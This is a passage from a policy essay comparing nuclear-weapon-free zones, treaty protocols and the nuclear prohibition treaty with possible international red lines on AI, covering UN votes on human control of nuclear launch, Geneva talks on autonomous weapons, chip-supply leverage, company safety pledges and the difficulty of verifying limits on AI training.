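None of these governments argued for letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024 China and the United States affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and France and Britain have made a similar statement. The resolution goes well beyond that decision and applies to the whole command system. The Western complaint about benefits is accurate, because the text mentions AI's potential to help verify disarmament but not its potential to make warning systems more reliable. But it is a weak reason to vote no, since the resolution allows AI in command systems as long as humans stay in control.

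The Assembly also passed its yearly resolution supporting the prohibition treaty that day, by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. The resolution on nuclear command had almost the same number of supporters but only a fifth as many opponents. Many umbrella states seem to have abstained on it. Japan did so in committee, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). American allies apparently find a narrow safety rule easier to tolerate than a rejection of nuclear deterrence, even when the same countries propose both.

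Mennesson and Harjani regard the resolution as a first step because it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. But *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, argues that rivalry and uneven commitments limit what the resolution can do. Lederer's *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (2026) reports that the prohibition treaty's parties repeated the demand at their review conference in December 2026, which all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted.

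### The talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2016, governments in an expert group in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. The group is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

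Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed negotiating a binding agreement at the convention's review conference that November. The United States wanted a non-binding one, and Russia said it was too early for restrictions or bans, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026).

A clear majority supported a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, by Løvold (2026), describes how the text was weakened on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the first had been replaced with "elaborate" and the second removed. Løvold works for a fund that favours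 a treaty, but a wire report in Arab News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), also describes a softened agreement to keep talking for two more years.

Løvold concludes that countries serious about the problem will have to go elsewhere. They have the votes, since 163 countries backed that autumn's General Assembly resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Assembly can start treaty talks by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear ban, and four of the seven countries behind the Geneva proposal also sponsored the nuclear ban talks. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that discussions had already begun to spread from Geneva to New York in 2025.

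A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated in New York would probably lack Russia and the United States, but it could still restrict some of its members. No member of the nuclear ban had nuclear weapons to give up, whereas Brazil and Belgium have arms industries that could build autonomous weapons, so they would be promising not to build weapons they might otherwise build.

### Denying access, as a zone does

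Where zone members refuse to host nuclear weapons, countries worried about AI could deny its developers sites for data centres, customers or supplies.

Refusing to host data centres would achieve little alone. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States and China, and a company turned away by Norway could build in Texas, much as the US Navy could do without New Zealand's ports. Members would probably achieve more by admitting data centres on condition that inspectors can see what they are used for, because they would at least know what happened on their own territory.

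Middle powers have more influence over AI companies that want to sell to their citizens. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT, its chatbot, in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy controls and an age check. The European Union now bans some uses of AI throughout a much larger market. But a market ban applies only to products that a company wants to sell, so a company could still use a dangerous model for research inside its own laboratories.

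Middle powers have the most leverage over AI through the supplies needed to make chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial source of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory they need, and Japan supplies essential chemicals. Because each of these suppliers is hard to replace, two or three governments could do more to slow AI development by withholding supplies than a hundred votes in the General Assembly could. The effect would be gradual, since chips already in data centres would keep working for years.

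The governments with this power are unlikely to use it against the United States. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are umbrella states, and Taiwan depends on American arms. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington some control over where they are exported. The Netherlands has denied China the most advanced machines since 2019, at American urging. This shows that a middle power can withhold chip technology from a great power, but so far only with another great power's support. Austria and Mexico, which have led the campaigns for new rules, control very little of the supply chain. Amadori and colleagues' plan would therefore depend on countries that have avoided much milder disputes with Washington.

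### Asking outsiders for a promise, as a protocol does

A group of countries could write a protocol on AI like those attached to the zone treaties, in which outside governments promise not to cross a red line. Companies cannot ratify treaties, but they could make the same promise in a contract. A government could require the promise from any company that wants to sell AI systems to it or in the country. A court in a member country could then fine a company that broke the promise, which no court can do to a nuclear power under the Treaty of Tlatelolco.

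Leading AI companies have already made promises of this kind to governments in general. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, they pledged to define thresholds at which a system's risks would become intolerable. But each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them. In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That resembles Britain's declaration on Latin America, and OPANAL has not managed to get such declarations withdrawn after ratification. Countries drafting an AI protocol would do better to settle the exceptions first, as ASEAN is trying to do, even if fewer companies sign at the start.

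Middle powers can choose the wording of a company's promise and what they offer in return, but they do not control the government that has authority over the company. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War, and in early 2026 it refused to drop terms that barred the department from using its systems for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. Those terms could bind the department only while it used Anthropic's systems, and the department could look for another supplier. A promise about military uses would therefore be worth much more from Washington or Beijing than from a company.

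### Stigma without the leaders, as a ban does

The prohibition treaty relies mainly on stigma, and AI companies are probably more vulnerable to stigma than nuclear-armed governments. They compete for researchers who can easily change jobs, and they sell to the public in countries that might join a ban. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to uphold the limits that Anthropic had defended. Countries that joined a ban could also withhold their own purchases and press their pension funds to sell shares in the companies.

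Stigma works best against a company that would lose little by giving way. The last American maker of cluster munitions stopped producing them when orders were weak, while the large nuclear contractors have kept their nuclear work. An AI company could give up contracts for autonomous weapons and remain profitable. A rule against training more capable models would affect its main business, and to accept one it would have to believe that its rivals were stopping too. Stigma is therefore more promising for red lines on particular uses of AI than for limits on its capabilities.

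A ban is also easier to agree on before anyone depends on what it prohibits. In 1995 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army relied on them, and all five nuclear-weapon states eventually joined the ban. Few governments would give up much today by promising to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions. A limit on using AI to improve AI is already harder to agree on, because companies do this every day, and it will get harder as the practice becomes more established.

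### One red line under three designs

The proposal that no AI system may have authority over a nuclear launch is a good test of the designs, because nuclear powers have already accepted part of it.

A zone would do the least, because its members have no nuclear weapons and so no launch authority to delegate. Denying chips would not help either, since software that recommends a launch might need only a few processors, and the nuclear powers have plenty. A few countries could attach conditions to the bases they host. Australia hosts the satellite relay at Pine Gap, and Denmark allows an American early-warning radar in Greenland. Either could insist on human control in return, but neither could inspect the software in an American command centre, and both want American protection.

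A protocol fits better. It could be one sentence in which each nuclear-armed state promises that only a human being will ever decide to use nuclear weapons. Four of the five nuclear-weapon states have said something close to this, but their statements are political, and President Joe Biden, who made the American one with Xi Jinping, has left office. The reasoning that bound France in 1974 would probably not apply to these statements, because neither Biden nor Xi gave any sign of intending a legal commitment. Ratifying a protocol would make the promise legally binding, even after the leaders who made the statements leave office.

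The drafters would probably have to accept a narrower text than the 2025 resolution, as ASEAN did when it revised its protocol. A text limited to the launch decision would answer the objection that AI can make command systems work better. Russia might still insist that the nuclear powers talk among themselves first. The Trump administration may object to any such treaty on principle. Its delegation said that the broader 2025 resolution on military AI risked "creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

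The narrow promise would also leave a serious danger unaddressed. Speakers at a forum before the prohibition treaty's review conference warned that AI could leave leaders less time to weigh their options in a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). If a system wrongly identified incoming missiles and recommended retaliation, a president with six minutes to approve it would still make the decision, but only on information and advice from the machine. RSIS also warns that operators under pressure may trust such a recommendation because it looks objective.

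A ban written by the majority could define human control without the nuclear powers' agreement. It could require, for example, that a second warning system without AI confirm an attack before anyone considers a response. The nuclear powers would not have to comply, but their legislators and allies could ask whether they met the definition. The countries that proposed the 2025 resolution could start with such a definition and offer the one-sentence protocol separately, so that a dispute over the definition would not delay the protocol.

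Whichever design the members chose, nobody outside a nuclear-armed state could check whether that state was keeping the rule, because command systems are among a government's most secret systems. The members would depend on published policies, leaks and what the nuclear powers told one another, as Latin American governments depended on Britain's word about its ships in 1982.

### Where the comparison breaks down

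A nuclear explosion is hard to hide. Hundreds of monitoring stations measure shock waves and sample the air for radioactive particles, and they detected North Korea's first test in 2006, although it was smaller than a kiloton. Very small tests can still lead to disputes, as the American accusation against China shows. Training an AI model leaves much less to detect. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre and help analysts estimate its power use, but they can't show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Developers may also reach a dangerous capability by using better methods with hardware they already have.

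A red line on training therefore needs inspectors, or monitoring equipment, inside the data centres. The Global Call proposes an international body modelled on the IAEA for this. Middle powers could admit inspectors to their own data centres, but the data centres in the United States and China matter most. Red lines on products are easier to check than most nuclear rules, because anyone with an account can test whether a public chatbot pretends to be human or produces banned images.

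Private ownership of AI gives middle powers companies they can fine, sue or refuse to do business with. But it also makes a government's promise only as reliable as its control over its companies. A company may move work to a country outside the agreement, whereas a nuclear power could not move its arsenal to escape a treaty.

The central requirement of a nuclear-weapon-free zone, the total absence of nuclear weapons, also has no equivalent for AI, which schools, hospitals and offices in every member country already use. An AI rule has to separate forbidden uses from ordinary ones that run on the same chips and often on the same model. IAEA safeguards draw a similar line between reactors and bombs, but they work by tracking uranium and plutonium, which inspectors can weigh. A model can be copied in minutes, with nothing missing from the original for inspectors to detect.

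In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make a broader criticism: they consider nuclear weapons the wrong comparison for AI except in its military uses. They prefer the comparison with nuclear power, where the main concern is accidents. They also doubt that governments can stop AI from spreading by restricting who may have it. This is a strong objection to any plan to keep AI in general out of a region, but it hardly affects the proposals on nuclear launch and autonomous weapons, which are military. The proposed line against AI that improves itself without human authorisation is the difficult case, because companies would be developing such AI privately, for commercial reasons, and with methods they also use for ordinary products. The nuclear treaties offer the least guidance there, because no zone or ban has had to restrict a civilian industry that its own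 members were eager to build.
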